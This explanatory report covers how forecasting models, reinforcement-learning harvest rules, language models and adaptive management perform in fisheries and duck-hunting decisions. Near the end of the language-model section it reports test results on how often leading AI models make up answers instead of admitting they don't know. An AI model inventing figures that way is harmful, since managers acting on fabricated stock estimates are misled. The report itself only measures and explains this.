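Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem in general terms. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write *θ* for a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the data that arise when people act on that model, and *ℓ* for the loss, a measure of how bad each prediction is. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it causes:

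$$
PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)
$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model fits the data that it causes any better:

$$
\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)
$$

Retraining a stable model on new data produces the same model. But retraining compares every alternative on data from a world that the current model shaped, not on the data that would have resulted from using that alternative.

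A version of the paper's coin example shows the difference. A forecaster gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + *θ*, and the forecast influences the coin, so the true chance is 0.7 + 0.25*θ*. The two are equal when *θ* is about 0.27, at a 77% chance of heads. This model is stable, and its forecasts are right on average. With *θ* = 0.4, the forecaster gives a 90% chance, but heads comes up only 80% of the time. The average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 instead of 0.179, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

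The gap can be much larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable model can be the worst one available. In a simple case of their proof, the loss, which should be as low as possible, is −*θz* + *θ*²/2. The data follow the model as *z* = 0.75*θ*, and *θ* can be anything from −1 to 1. A model with *θ* = 1 has a loss of −0.25. Retraining it on the existing data gives *θ* = 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed the same. But the data change with the model, and the loss rises to −0.14. Each further round of retraining also appears to lower the loss but raises it once the data respond. The model approaches the stable point, *θ* = 0, where the loss is 0, the highest possible. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas make sense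 outside it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Fishing seldom has only a weak effect, and in Boettiger's example the choice of model determines whether the fleet leaves a stock of 5 or 8.

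The corrected version of model 2 resembles a stable model, because its policy keeps the stock near 5, where its forecasts are right. The comparison with performative prediction is not exact, because that theory assumes that a given model causes the same data whenever people use it, whereas a fish stock also depends on past catches. If the loss is forecast error, even the optimal model may be a bad guide for a fishery. A manager could make perfect forecasts by catching every fish, since the next survey would find none. The loss has to measure what the manager wants from the fishery.

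### How common is the trap?

Nobody knows how often the model with the best forecasts gives worse advice than another model. Boettiger acknowledges that simulated examples cannot show how often this trap occurs in practice. The 2021 draft gives two conditions for it: another model has the same best policy as the true system, and the manager's set of models omits the true system. These conditions make the trap possible but don't guarantee it.

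Learning can work well when the set of models includes the true one. In an online lab notebook, Boettiger (2012) reported that simulated managers quickly identified the correct model, even when they started out strongly favoring the wrong one. But no model of a real fishery includes everything that matters. A flexible nonparametric model could also escape the trap in the one-species example if it had data from enough different stock sizes, but a fishery held near 5 does not supply such data.

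Boettiger argues that the trap is more likely in complex, partly observed systems, especially where managers have few options, because many models will forecast about equally well and many will lead to the best policy. But having few options also makes the models that forecast well more likely to lead to the best policy, so this argument does not establish that the trap is common.

The size of the loss also depends on the manager's initial beliefs. The manager began 99% sure of model 1, though nothing they could observe justified that confidence. A manager who began equally sure of a model with bad forecasts and bad advice would probably have gained from learning. The manager who did not learn did well mainly because model 1 happened to have the right peak. Boettiger instead attributes this success to greater uncertainty, which made the policy more robust, but that manager was 99% certain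 of one model.

No one appears to have since tested the trap directly in a real fishery. In the closest later work, *Balancing Monitoring and Management in the Adaptive Management of an Invasive Species*, Thompson, Olden and Converse (2025) simulated 61 strategies for controlling flowering rush, an invasive water plant, in the Columbia River over ten years. The strategy that removed the plant most effectively was rarely the one with the least biased estimates. Data from volunteers improved estimates of how easily searchers could find the plant, but did not always improve control.

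That result supports the broader claim that better estimates don't always lead to better outcomes, but for a different reason. The simulated crews had a fixed number of hours, so the more time they spent searching for plants, the less they had for removing them. Boettiger's manager did worse because of the information, even though getting it used up no resources. Thompson and colleagues also conclude that strategies that involved learning where the plant was densest commonly did best, although the differences were small. When the budget was largest and the invasion was established, a fixed route did slightly better than routes based on estimates of the plant's density.

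Boettiger still supports forecasting. In *Near-term ecological forecasting for climate change action* (2024), he joins Dietze, White and other colleagues in calling for many more ecological forecasts, which scientists would update repeatedly as new data arrive. They expect this to improve both decisions and scientific understanding, as it did for weather forecasting. But people cannot change tomorrow's weather by acting on the forecast, so meteorologists can improve their models without facing this trap.

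### Ways out

Boettiger mainly recommends considering a broader set of models instead of narrowing it to the best forecaster. EDM could help by producing possible futures that the mechanistic models miss, but managers who choose it only for its forecasting skill could make the trap more likely. The added models also need to differ in the right way, as the 42 candidates showed.

A manager could also try something that none of the models recommends, such as temporarily cutting the quota to let the stock grow to sizes where model 2's errors are easier to see. Or the manager could do without forecasts, for instance by raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it otherwise. Some reinforcement learning (RL) programs take this approach much further.

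The remaining option, which Schindler and Hilborn recommend, is a policy that works acceptably under every plausible model. In the one-species example, leaving a stock of about 6.2 would give roughly 95% of the largest sustainable catch under both model 1 and model 2. A manager could calculate this without knowing which model was better. In the true system, this policy would yield about 1.1 a year, compared with 0.6 for leaving 5 and 1.6 for leaving 8. It falls short of the best because neither model has the true shape, but it recovers about half of what the manager would lose by trusting the model with the better forecasts.

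## How good is the harvest advice that AI systems produce?

In simulated fisheries, AI programs can give harvest advice as good as carefully tuned simple rules do, and occasionally much better. But researchers have usually tested each program in the simulator it was trained in, which cannot show whether the advice would work in a real fishery. No fishery manager appears to have used a harvest rule trained by machine learning to set a real quota.

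### How a program learns a harvest rule

The manager in Boettiger's simulations went wrong by choosing the model with the best forecasts. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches for a good harvest rule directly, without first choosing a model by its forecasts. It needs a simulator, because learning by trial and error on a real lake would take thousands of years and wipe out the fish many times.

In each simulated year, the program receives an observation, such as a survey estimate of biomass, and responds with an action, here an exploitation rate (the share of the fish to catch). The simulator removes that share and simulates the growth, breeding and deaths of the survivors. The program then receives a reward, such as the weight of the catch, and the next year begins.

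The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. If *o* is the observation and *θ* stands for those numbers, the exploitation rate in year *t* is

$$
U_t = f_\theta(o_t)
$$

Training adjusts *θ* to increase the expected total reward:

$$
J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]
$$

Here *r* is the reward in each year, and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* at 0.99, a fish caught 50 years from now is worth about 60% of one caught today. When an action leads to more reward than usual, the training algorithm changes *θ* to make that action more likely in similar situations. Because later rewards count too, the program can learn to give up a catch now for a larger one later.

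Researchers call this approach model-free because the program uses the simulator's output but not its equations. The term can mislead, because the program still depends on the simulator, which is itself a model. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) explains that scientists use real data to build the simulator, and the program then learns from the simulator. Errors in how the simulator represents the fish will therefore carry over into the rule.

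Chapman and colleagues describe an alternative in which a program learns from historical records, as one did from hospital records of sepsis patients. Few ecosystems have that much data. It is also hard to estimate from old records how well a rule that nobody followed would have worked.

### What the trained rules achieved on walleye

Alberta allocates the walleye harvest of about 30 lakes by lottery. *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a fishery with 20 age classes. On average, recruitment is 10 to 30 times its usual level in one year out of 40. A simulated survey measures biomass and mean fish weight, each with a typical error of 10%.

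Training covered 6 million simulated years and took a little under two hours on a commercial graphics processor. The team then tested each rule in 500 runs of 1,000 years, for three goals. The first was total catch. The second was a steady catch, for which they raised each year's catch to the power of 0.6, so that a catch of 1 in each of two years scores 2, while a catch of 2 in one year and none in the other scores about 1.5. The third was trophy fishing, where only fish older than 10 counted.

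Two of the simple rules have the standard form, in which there is no fishing below X1 and the fishing rate rises to Y2 at X2. The default version follows Canadian government guidance, and the optimized version uses values of X1, X2 and Y2 found by computer search. The scores are averages and can't be compared across goals.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same exploitation rate every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
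| Default precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Optimized precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network using biomass | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network using biomass and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, the networks only matched the optimized simple rule. Each average over 500 runs is accurate to about one point, so the small gap between 250 and 253 may be chance. The default rule's 229 is clearly worse. Most of the improvement over the default rule came from choosing better values for X1, X2 and Y2, which does not require a neural network.

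Very different rules also gave similar total catches. Taking 13% of the stock every year scored 237, while the optimized rule, which takes up to 63% when fish are abundant, scored 253. A manager who chose the steadier rule would give up about 6% of the catch.

For trophy fish, the network that used mean weight scored 32% more than the best simple rule. The network without mean weight scored only 93, so the extra observation was essential. But none of the simple rules used mean weight. A rule such as "fish hard when the average fish is heavy, and otherwise not at all" might capture much of the gain, and a manager could easily understand it.

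### Discovery or error?

Many managers would hesitate to follow the winning trophy rule. It recommends no fishing for long periods, then short bursts that remove about three-quarters of the catchable fish each year. When biomass is already high, it also recommends less fishing as biomass rises further, whereas the standard rules never lower the rate as a stock grows.

The bursts make sense because fishing in this simulator also kills fish too young to count as trophies, so it is better to leave a large year class alone until it is old enough. The rule typically fishes hard 8 to 15 years after a large recruitment year. Carl Walters, who co-wrote the study, had shown in 1969 that such pulse fishing is best when a fleet cannot avoid killing fish of all ages. The program arrived at the same strategy by trial and error, which suggests that the bursts suit the problem and are not a fault in training.

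The drop in fishing at high biomass is harder to judge. Very high biomass may mean that a large year class is still growing and that much of the weight is in fish below trophy age. The paper calls the behavior "highly non-intuitive" and does not test it separately from the bursts. An overseer could test it by holding the fishing rate constant at high biomass and rerunning the simulations. If the score did not fall, the drop in fishing would be serving no purpose.

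Some of the networks' other behavior was clearly wrong. For a steady catch, the network with mean weight scored 391, although it could have matched the other network's score of about 402 by ignoring mean weight. Its recommendations varied with the noise in the survey. For trophy fish, the network using only biomass scored lower than a constant rate, which it could have reproduced. Such failures are easy to find by comparing a complicated rule with simpler ones that it can reproduce. The optimized precautionary rule fails the same check, because it becomes a constant rate when X1 and X2 are near zero but scored 89 instead of 96. "Optimized" therefore meant only that the rule was the best one the search had found.

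*Pretty darn good control* reports a more dangerous error. In a simulated fishery with one species, the best strategy is to stop fishing when the stock is low. The trained rule mostly did this, but it recommended heavy fishing at some of the very lowest stock sizes. The researchers' likely explanation is that stocks often collapsed early in training, and catching the last fish before an unavoidable collapse earned a little extra reward. The program soon learned to avoid collapses, so it rarely returned to those stock sizes and never corrected the error.

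*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) found a similar weakness at the other extreme. For a simple fishery, a trained rule differed most from the known best rule at large stock sizes, which the simulations rarely reached. A program could report how often its training covered conditions like the present ones, much as empirical dynamic modeling (EDM) can report the distance to the nearest past situation. That would warn a manager about unfamiliar stock sizes, but not about a simulator that was wrong throughout.

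The 500 test runs for walleye cannot reveal that second problem because they used the same equations as the training runs. They did use new random events, so they show that the score of 127 was not luck, but they don't show that real walleye behave like simulated ones. The survey errors in the simulator were also independent from year to year, so they averaged out, whereas the errors for northern cod went in the same direction for years.

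The simulator also favors bursts of fishing because it applies the recommended rate directly to the true stock, which a real manager can only estimate. At a rate of 0.75, an estimate that is 20% too high sets the total allowable catch (TAC) at 90% of the catchable fish, and one that is a third too high sets it at 100%. Under the best constant rate for trophy fish, 8.4%, an estimate a third too high would raise the catch to only about 11%. The test therefore left out estimation error, which is much more dangerous for the winning rule than for the simple rules it beat.

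### What if the simulator is wrong?

*Pretty darn good control* tested RL in more complicated fisheries. In its three-species simulator, a predator eats two competing species. The reward was the total catch over up to 200 years, minus a penalty if any species nearly died out. RL and the simple rules did about equally well when only one species was fished, but RL did better when both prey species were. It still did better when the growth rate of one prey species fell by half over a century to simulate climate change.

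The trained rule did better mainly because it responded to the predator. When the predator became scarce, the rule reduced fishing on its prey, and the predator recovered. The simple rules set fishing either by the size of each fished stock alone or at a fixed rate. Lowering the fixed rates made near-extinctions less common but also reduced the catch considerably.

As in the walleye study, the simple rules used less information than the network. The team also left out the sloped precautionary rule that many fisheries use, which matched RL's total catch in that study. The simulated managers knew the exact size of every stock and could carry out every decision perfectly. RL's lead over the rules a real manager would consider may therefore be smaller than it was in this comparison.

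The team changed the simulator's parameters at random, typically by up to 20%, to check that the result did not depend on one choice of values. RL kept its advantage over rules that stop fishing below a fixed stock size. But the team trained a new network for each altered simulator, so the test shows that the training method works in many fisheries, not that a rule trained for one fishery would work if the real one turned out to be different.

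That would require training a rule in one simulator and running it, unchanged, in another that differs in ways scientists consider plausible. For instance, natural deaths might rise, as they did for northern cod, or the survey might overestimate the stock for ten years. None of these RL studies did this. The 2023 paper instead proposes training a single program on many different models, and describes this as probably necessary before RL can manage fisheries successfully.

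### Learning near a tipping point

An earlier study, *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (Boettiger, Mangel and Munch, 2014), did not use RL but comes closer to the missing test, because its program had to learn about a system without its equations. The study simulated a stock with a tipping point at a size of 5. The stock grows toward 8 if it is above that point and dwindles to nothing if it is below. The program had to recommend catches from 40 years of data, all from a healthy stock.

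The usual approach is to fit several models and choose one using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. Here, that approach favored a Ricker model, which has no tipping point, over the true model. Near a stock of 8, the Ricker model fits about as well and has fewer parameters. On one common score, where lower is better, it got −30.1, compared with −24.5 for the true model. But whatever the growth rate, a Ricker model with an unfished stock of 8 implies that the best stock to leave in the water is 4 or less, which is below the tipping point. In 100 simulations, managers who followed the Ricker model consistently crashed the stock.

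The alternative was a Gaussian process, a nonparametric model that keeps a whole range of curves consistent with the data instead of a single one. The curves agree where there are data and spread apart where there are none. In the simplest case, with one perfectly accurate observation at a stock size of *x*₀, the share of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains at stock size *x* is

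$$
1 - e^{-(x-x_0)^2/\ell^2}
$$

where *ℓ* sets how far the information from one observation reaches. If *ℓ* is 1 and the observation is at 7, about 22% of the uncertainty remains at 6.5, but more than 99.9% remains at 4.

A standard algorithm then works out the best catch *h* for each stock size *x*, starting from the last year and working backward:

$$
V_t(x) = \max_h \left\{ h + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(X_{t+1})\right] \right\}
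$$

*V* is the value of all catches from year *t* onward, *X* is next year's stock, and *δ* again discounts later catches. The equation averages over all the possible curves. Suppose that leaving 6 is safe under nearly all of them, but leaving 4 causes a collapse under half. Fishing down to 4 adds 2 to this year's catch but risks half the value of all future catches, so the algorithm keeps the stock within the range that the data cover.

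This rule came close to the best possible result, and did so again on 96 further data sets with different parameters, amounts of noise and equations. In the case the paper describes in detail, it even did better than the true equation, which led to too little fishing when its parameters were estimated from the data.

The rule still recommended catching every remaining fish if the stock fell below a certain size. This was correct given its goal, because a stock below the tipping point will die out and a fish left in the water is then worth nothing. The true model led to the same advice. A real manager would probably close the fishery, since the estimated tipping point might be wrong and people value a fish stock for more than its catch. The RL rule that fished hard at very low stock sizes made a similar recommendation by mistake. An overseer could not tell from the recommendations alone which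 one was a mistake, but could prevent both by banning fishing below a fixed stock size.

The study has other limits. It covered only one species, the manager measured the stock exactly, and the researchers told the model that a stock of zero stays at zero. A rule that keeps a stock within the range of sizes in the data could also keep a long-overfished stock small.

### How close has a trained rule come to a real quota?

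*Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* (Carruthers, 2021) proposed an AI rule for setting catch limits in a major commercial fishery. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets those limits, was comparing candidate rules by management strategy evaluation (MSE). This method tests each rule in simulations where the catches it recommends affect the stock. Bluefin from the eastern and western Atlantic mix at sea, which makes it hard to tell how many fish belong to each population.

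Carruthers trained two neural networks without RL to estimate the biomass in the eastern and western Atlantic from catches and abundance indices. Each network had about 2,000 adjustable numbers and was trained on simulated data, for which the true biomass is known. On simulated data held back for testing, typical errors were about 13% in the east and 18% in the west. A simple formula then set each TAC as a fixed share of the estimated biomass. The formula could not raise a TAC by more than 25% or cut it by more than 35% at a time, which limited the damage from any single bad estimate.

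In the simulations, this rule adjusted catches to the size of the stock better than the conventional candidates did. It allowed more fishing where the tuna were productive and left more fish in the water where the tuna were unproductive. The networks also gave some odd results, such as an estimate for the east that in certain cases fell when an abundance index from Portuguese traps rose. Carruthers considers such complicated responses natural where two stocks mix, but did not show that this one was right.

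Carruthers also raised the main objection to the result, which is that the networks had trained on the same 96 versions of the fishery that the test used, although with different random events. In some versions, recruitment shifts in year 10. That year was only an example, but a flexible rule could come to depend on it and fail if the real shift came in year 20. People can make the same mistake when they repeatedly adjust a conventional rule until it does well on the same test. Carruthers therefore suggested testing all the candidates on simulated fisheries that nobody had used to design them.

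The neural network was not among the four candidates left on ICCAT's list by 2022, and ICCAT adopted a conventional rule that year. The network was never tested on real tuna, though this outcome does not show that it would have done worse. The walleye rules are further from use. A project summary from Michigan State University describes their benefit to managers as a better understanding of the theory behind harvest rules.

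### Language models in simulated fisheries

A manager can ask a language model for advice without training anything. *Exploring AI Performance In Dynamic Decision-Making* (Paranoan, Putranti and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4o in charge of a simulated fishing fleet. Each year the model received figures on the fleet's finances and the fish, and decided how many boats to order and how many to leave in port. Human players in the original 1990s experiment had tended to buy too many boats and deplete the stock. GPT-4o expanded the fleet when conditions were good and stopped when the fish declined. It finished with 22,500 Norwegian kroner, compared with 20,000 for the human players.

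This is weak evidence, because the team ran the simulation only once. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment or of good strategies for similar problems. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest changing the simulation's parameters so that a memorized answer would no longer work. GPT-4o is also well behind the leading models of late 2026, so its performance is a poor guide to theirs.

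Other researchers have tested whether several language models can share a fishery. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives five copies of the same model a lake with 100 tons of fish. As *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes, each copy privately chooses how much to catch every month, and the remaining fish then reproduce. In the fishery version, they double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons:

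$$
h_{t+1} = \min\left(100,\ 2(h_t - c_t)\right)
$$

Here *h* is the stock and *c* is the total catch. If each model takes 10 tons, 50 remain, and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake.

In the original experiments, only a few models kept the fishery going. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not reason about the long-term consequences of catching fish. Later work suggests that instructions can help. *Theory of Scene* (2026) prompts each model to work out what the others are doing and whether they are competing for the same thing. In its published example, each of the five models then chose to catch 10 tons.

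In that example, one model's reasoning wrongly described the lake's fish stock as growing logistically. The mistake did no harm because leaving 50 tons is the right choice under both growth rules. But if the stock did grow logistically at the stated rate, 50 tons would become only 75, and if the models kept taking 10 tons each, they would empty the lake in the third month. As in Boettiger's simulations, a wrong population model led to the right decision, so no one could have detected the mistake from the decision alone.

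GovSim mainly tests restraint and cooperation, and much less the ability to assess a fish stock. It gives the models the exact size of the stock and has no bad years for the fish. Even simple reinforcement learning programs that use no language can do well. In *Kant-Q* (2026), one group of such programs kept the stock from collapsing for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tons each, although they shared the catch unequally and took more than the sustainable amount in 16% of cases. Programs that learned a single action for all five fishers caught 120 tons each, or 10 tons a month.

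Newer experiments have not always used the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with versions of GPT-4.1, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3, first released in 2024 and 2025. The early failures are therefore weak evidence about current models, which may manage GovSim's lake easily. Even so, success there would not show much about their advice on a real fish stock, where nobody knows how many fish there are or how fast they reproduce.

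With so much unknown, a useful advisor has to admit when it has no answer, and the leading models differ widely in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, for those they don't answer correctly, measures how often they guess instead of saying they don't know. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

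These rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model fails to answer 30 questions out of 100 correctly, a guessing rate of 59% means about 18 wrong answers and 12 admissions that it does not know. At 4%, there would be about one wrong answer. The questions are not about fisheries, and the firm ran the models at different effort settings, so a manager should test any model on the fishery in question. One way is to ask for the results of a survey that never took place, such as Alaska's longline survey in 2024, and check whether the model makes up a biomass estimate.

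## How can managers learn from their own interventions?

A harvest rule trained in a simulator is only as good as the simulator, and no simulator can establish how a real stock will respond to something nobody has tried. Managers learn that by acting and watching what happens, and adaptive management is a method for doing so. Before each decision, managers set out rival explanations of how the system works and what each one predicts. Afterward, they give more weight to the explanations whose predictions were accurate. The method has guided US duck hunting for three decades and helped Australia decide how to fish a damaged seabed, but most attempts at adaptive management never reached a real experiment.

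### Passive and active learning

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues, including Carl Walters, developed adaptive management in the 1970s. According to Rocha and colleagues, it came from researchers studying how ecosystems can change abruptly and then fail to change back. If such changes are hard to predict, managers can't wait for scientists to finish their research and have to learn while they manage.

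Under passive learning, managers choose whatever looks best on current knowledge and revise that knowledge when the results come in, so how much they learn is left to chance. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) gives the example of the North Sea, where fishing fell sharply during the First World War. The effect of this unplanned experiment on the stocks showed that overfishing was real.

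In active learning, managers choose some actions partly because the results will be informative. They might close one fishing ground and leave a similar one open, or cut a quota further than the best estimate requires. Boettiger's simulated manager was learning passively, holding the stock near 5 and never seeing how much a larger stock would yield.

### Three decades of duck seasons

The best-known passive program sets the rules for duck hunting in the United States. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest management working group meeting report* (2023), a group from US and Canadian wildlife agencies began reviewing the science behind the hunting seasons in 1992. The group also included the councils for the four flyways, the birds' main migration routes. The Service first used the group's framework in 1995.

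The group faced two old disputes about mallards, the most heavily hunted duck. One was about how much hunting reduces the number of ducks that survive the winter. Suppose that 30 of every 100 mallards would die over the winter without hunting, and that hunters shoot 10 in the autumn. If hunting deaths are additive, 30% of the remaining 90 still die, and 63 survive. If they are compensatory, hunters mostly take ducks that would have died anyway, and 70 still survive. The other dispute was about how much crowding reduces breeding. If crowding reduces it a lot, a population recovers quickly after losses and can support more hunting. Combining the two answers to each question gives four models.

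Each spring, crews count the breeding mallards and the ponds on the Canadian prairies, since ducks breed better in wet years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service then calculates which of a few fixed packages of hunting rules, from a closed season to a "liberal" one, has the best weighted average result across the models. In the Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2007 Hunting Season*, a count of 9.05 million mallards and 5.04 million ponds led to the liberal package. Each model also predicts the next count, and once that count is in, the Service uses it to update the models' weights by Bayes's rule.

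Suppose models A and B start with equal weights. Model A predicts 8.0 million ducks and model B predicts 9.0 million, each with a standard error of 0.7 million. The survey finds 8.2 million. The new weight of model A is

$$
w_A' = \frac{w_A L_A}{w_A L_A + w_B L_B}, \qquad L_i = e^{-(x-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma^2}
$$

where *x* is the survey result, *μ* is a model's prediction and *σ* is the standard error. *L* is close to 1 when a prediction is close to the survey and falls toward 0 as the miss grows. Model A missed by 0.2 million, so its *L* is 0.96. Model B missed by 0.8 million, so its *L* is 0.52. The weight of model A rises from 0.5 to 0.96 ÷ (0.96 + 0.52), or about 0.65, and model B's falls to 0.35.

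One survey is therefore weak evidence for either model, even when their predictions differ by a million ducks. If model A is right and the predictions stay that far apart, the odds in its favor take about three years on average to reach 19 to 1. If the predictions differ by only 0.2 million, that takes about 70 years. Managers running an active program would sometimes choose a season for which the models' predictions differ more.

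The real models also started with equal weights, a quarter each. Chapman and colleagues report that the weights have changed significantly since then. The counts have increased the weights of the models in which crowding only weakly affects breeding, but have been much less useful for determining whether hunting deaths are additive.

The Service has also changed the framework around the models. By the 2001 season it was calculating a separate choice for the Atlantic Flyway, where most mallards belong to a different population. In June 2026 it issued a direct final rule, *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), to replace yearly regulations with a memorandum every three years. The Service still decides harvest levels every year, and it updates the memorandum early if its decision frameworks call for a change. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting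 Season* says that some of its information will differ from earlier reports because adaptive management itself changes.

The decline in mallards is now a test of the program. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026), an article in the hunting press, reports that the Service's September 2026 count of all breeding ducks was 33.4 million, close to the long-term average, but mallards were at their lowest in 33 years. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* says the models still show that current hunting is sustainable, and predicts that the Service will recommend liberal seasons for all four flyways again in 2027–28. Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with many hunters among its members, blames drought and wetland loss for the decline.

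That explanation is plausible, because breeding depends so heavily on the ponds. But the Service has chosen liberal seasons almost every year since the 1990s, so its record contains little evidence of how mallards would respond to lighter hunting. Leg bands that hunters send in show what share of the ducks they shoot, but not directly how many of those ducks would have died anyway. The Service would learn more from a few restrictive seasons, but hunters would lose days in the field, and the restriction might turn out to have been unnecessary.

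### What if every model is wrong?

Bayes's rule compares the models only with each other. The weights always add to 1, so some model looks good even when all of them predict badly. Suppose the survey in the example had found only 6.0 million ducks. Model A would have missed by 2 million, almost three standard errors, which should happen about once in 230 years if the model is right. Its weight would still have risen from 0.5 to more than 0.99, because model B would have missed by even more.

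Updating the weights is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, managers consider whether the set of models is wrong, or whether the goals or available actions need to change. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service did this with its mallard models. It had used the same set since 1995, according to its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002), and revised them in 2002 after they had tended to predict more growth than the surveys showed. Because all the models shared this error, changing their weights could not have corrected it.

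Runge, Stroeve and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting failure of climate predictions*, offer a test for whether models' predictions have failed. For a single model, they check whether the observations are spread out as the model's probabilities imply. A set of models fails if no weighting of them can match the observations. They calculated that this test would have revealed a shift in the breeding distribution of northern pintails 20 years before biologists discovered it.

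A simpler check is to count how often surveys fall outside a model's 95% ranges. If the ranges are right, this should happen about once in 20 years. Three misses in ten years would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, provided the errors are independent. A failed test doesn't reveal what the model is missing, and a set of models can pass while giving bad advice, as Boettiger's fishery showed.

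Chapman and colleagues foresee a similar problem for the duck program. Its population model leaves out climate change, so relationships that held for decades may stop holding. Including climate change would make the model more realistic, but it would also introduce new uncertainties and make the best season harder to calculate.

### An experiment on Australia's Northwest Shelf

Australia tried something closer to active learning in the 1980s. Taiwanese boats had been trawling the Northwest Shelf, a tropical seabed off Western Australia, since 1972. In research surveys between 1962 and 1983, the total weight of fish stayed about the same, but emperors and snappers fell from 40–60% of it to about 10%, while threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10% to about 25%. This mattered little to the Taiwanese fleet, because emperors, snappers and threadfin bream sold for similar prices in Taiwan.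 But a small Australian trap fishery that started in 1984 depended on emperors and snappers.

The seabed had changed too. Trawlers brought up far less sponge in 1979 than in 1963. Scientists mounted cameras on their nets in 1983 and found emperors in about 2% of the photographs that showed large sponges and similar animals, but in only 0.3% of the others.

Sainsbury considered four explanations. Each group of fish might be responding only to fishing and to its own numbers. Bream and lizardfish might have increased because trawlers removed the emperors and snappers that had kept them down. The growing numbers of bream and lizardfish might instead be holding back the emperors and snappers. Or trawling might have destroyed the sponges and other seabed life that emperors and snappers live among. Sainsbury built two models of each explanation and gave all eight equal odds, because they all fitted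 the existing data.

Under three of the four explanations, the best plan was a trap fishery that took roughly 18% of the emperors and snappers each year, so distinguishing among those three would have had no value to managers. The best decision was different only if habitat was the cause. Traps would then let the seabed recover, and the fishery could eventually take about 45%.

Sainsbury then simulated what managers could expect to earn from several strategies, accounting for the cost of yearly surveys and assuming a 50% chance that a large trap fishery could develop in such a remote region.

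| Strategy | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Keep licensing the trawlers indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Switch at once to the trap fishery that looks best | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling for five years, survey the fish, then choose | 35.6 |
| Stop all fishing for two years, try traps for three, then choose | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and keep trawling the other half | 40.6 |
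| Know at once which explanation is right | 45.8 |

Five years of passive learning added almost nothing to the value of an immediate switch, because continued trawling could not show whether the habitat would recover. The experiment on half the shelf added 5.2 million dollars, half of what perfect knowledge would have been worth. Experiments shorter than about five years too often pointed to the wrong model, and those longer than about 15 years often cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

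These figures depend on the starting probabilities, which nobody can set objectively. The habitat explanation started at 25% because it accounted for two of the eight versions. If it had started at about 33%, the heavier trap fishery would have been the better immediate choice. Sainsbury acknowledges this weakness but points out that every assessment involves such judgments, usually without stating them.

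The state government liked the plan. The federal government at first preferred no change, but the two governments then closed part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in October 1985 and a second area in October 1987. Scientists could then compare three areas with different fishing histories, the two closed areas and the one left open. They found more fish in the closed areas in the years that followed.

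The experiment did not go as designed because Australian trawlers unexpectedly moved into the closed areas in 1988, and managers had to restrict them to keep some ground untrawled. Adaptive management was never the formal policy, and the governments had other reasons for the closures, but Sainsbury credits the analysis with a strong influence on what they did.

Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021) followed up the results in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities 25 years after the world's largest*. They report that a 1997 analysis found increases in both seabed life and its associated fish, confirming one of the hypotheses. In 2017 the team, which included Sainsbury, surveyed 100 sites on the shelf. Several kinds of evidence suggested that seabed life had largely recovered, to within a few percent of its estimated level before trawling. Fish had increased in most areas.

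Some areas did not fit the explanation. Fish had not increased significantly in an area closed to trawling since 1998, possibly because it never had much sponge habitat. They had increased in the area with the heaviest recent trawling and declined in the west, much of which was closed. Trawling had also fallen across the whole region, so part of the increase could be due to fewer fish killed by fishing rather than to the recovery of sponges. The experiment is good evidence that such a seabed can recover, but weaker evidence of how much habitat contributed to the increase in fish. With only three large areas, scientists could not easily separate the effect of a closure from other differences between the areas.

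### When is probing too dangerous?

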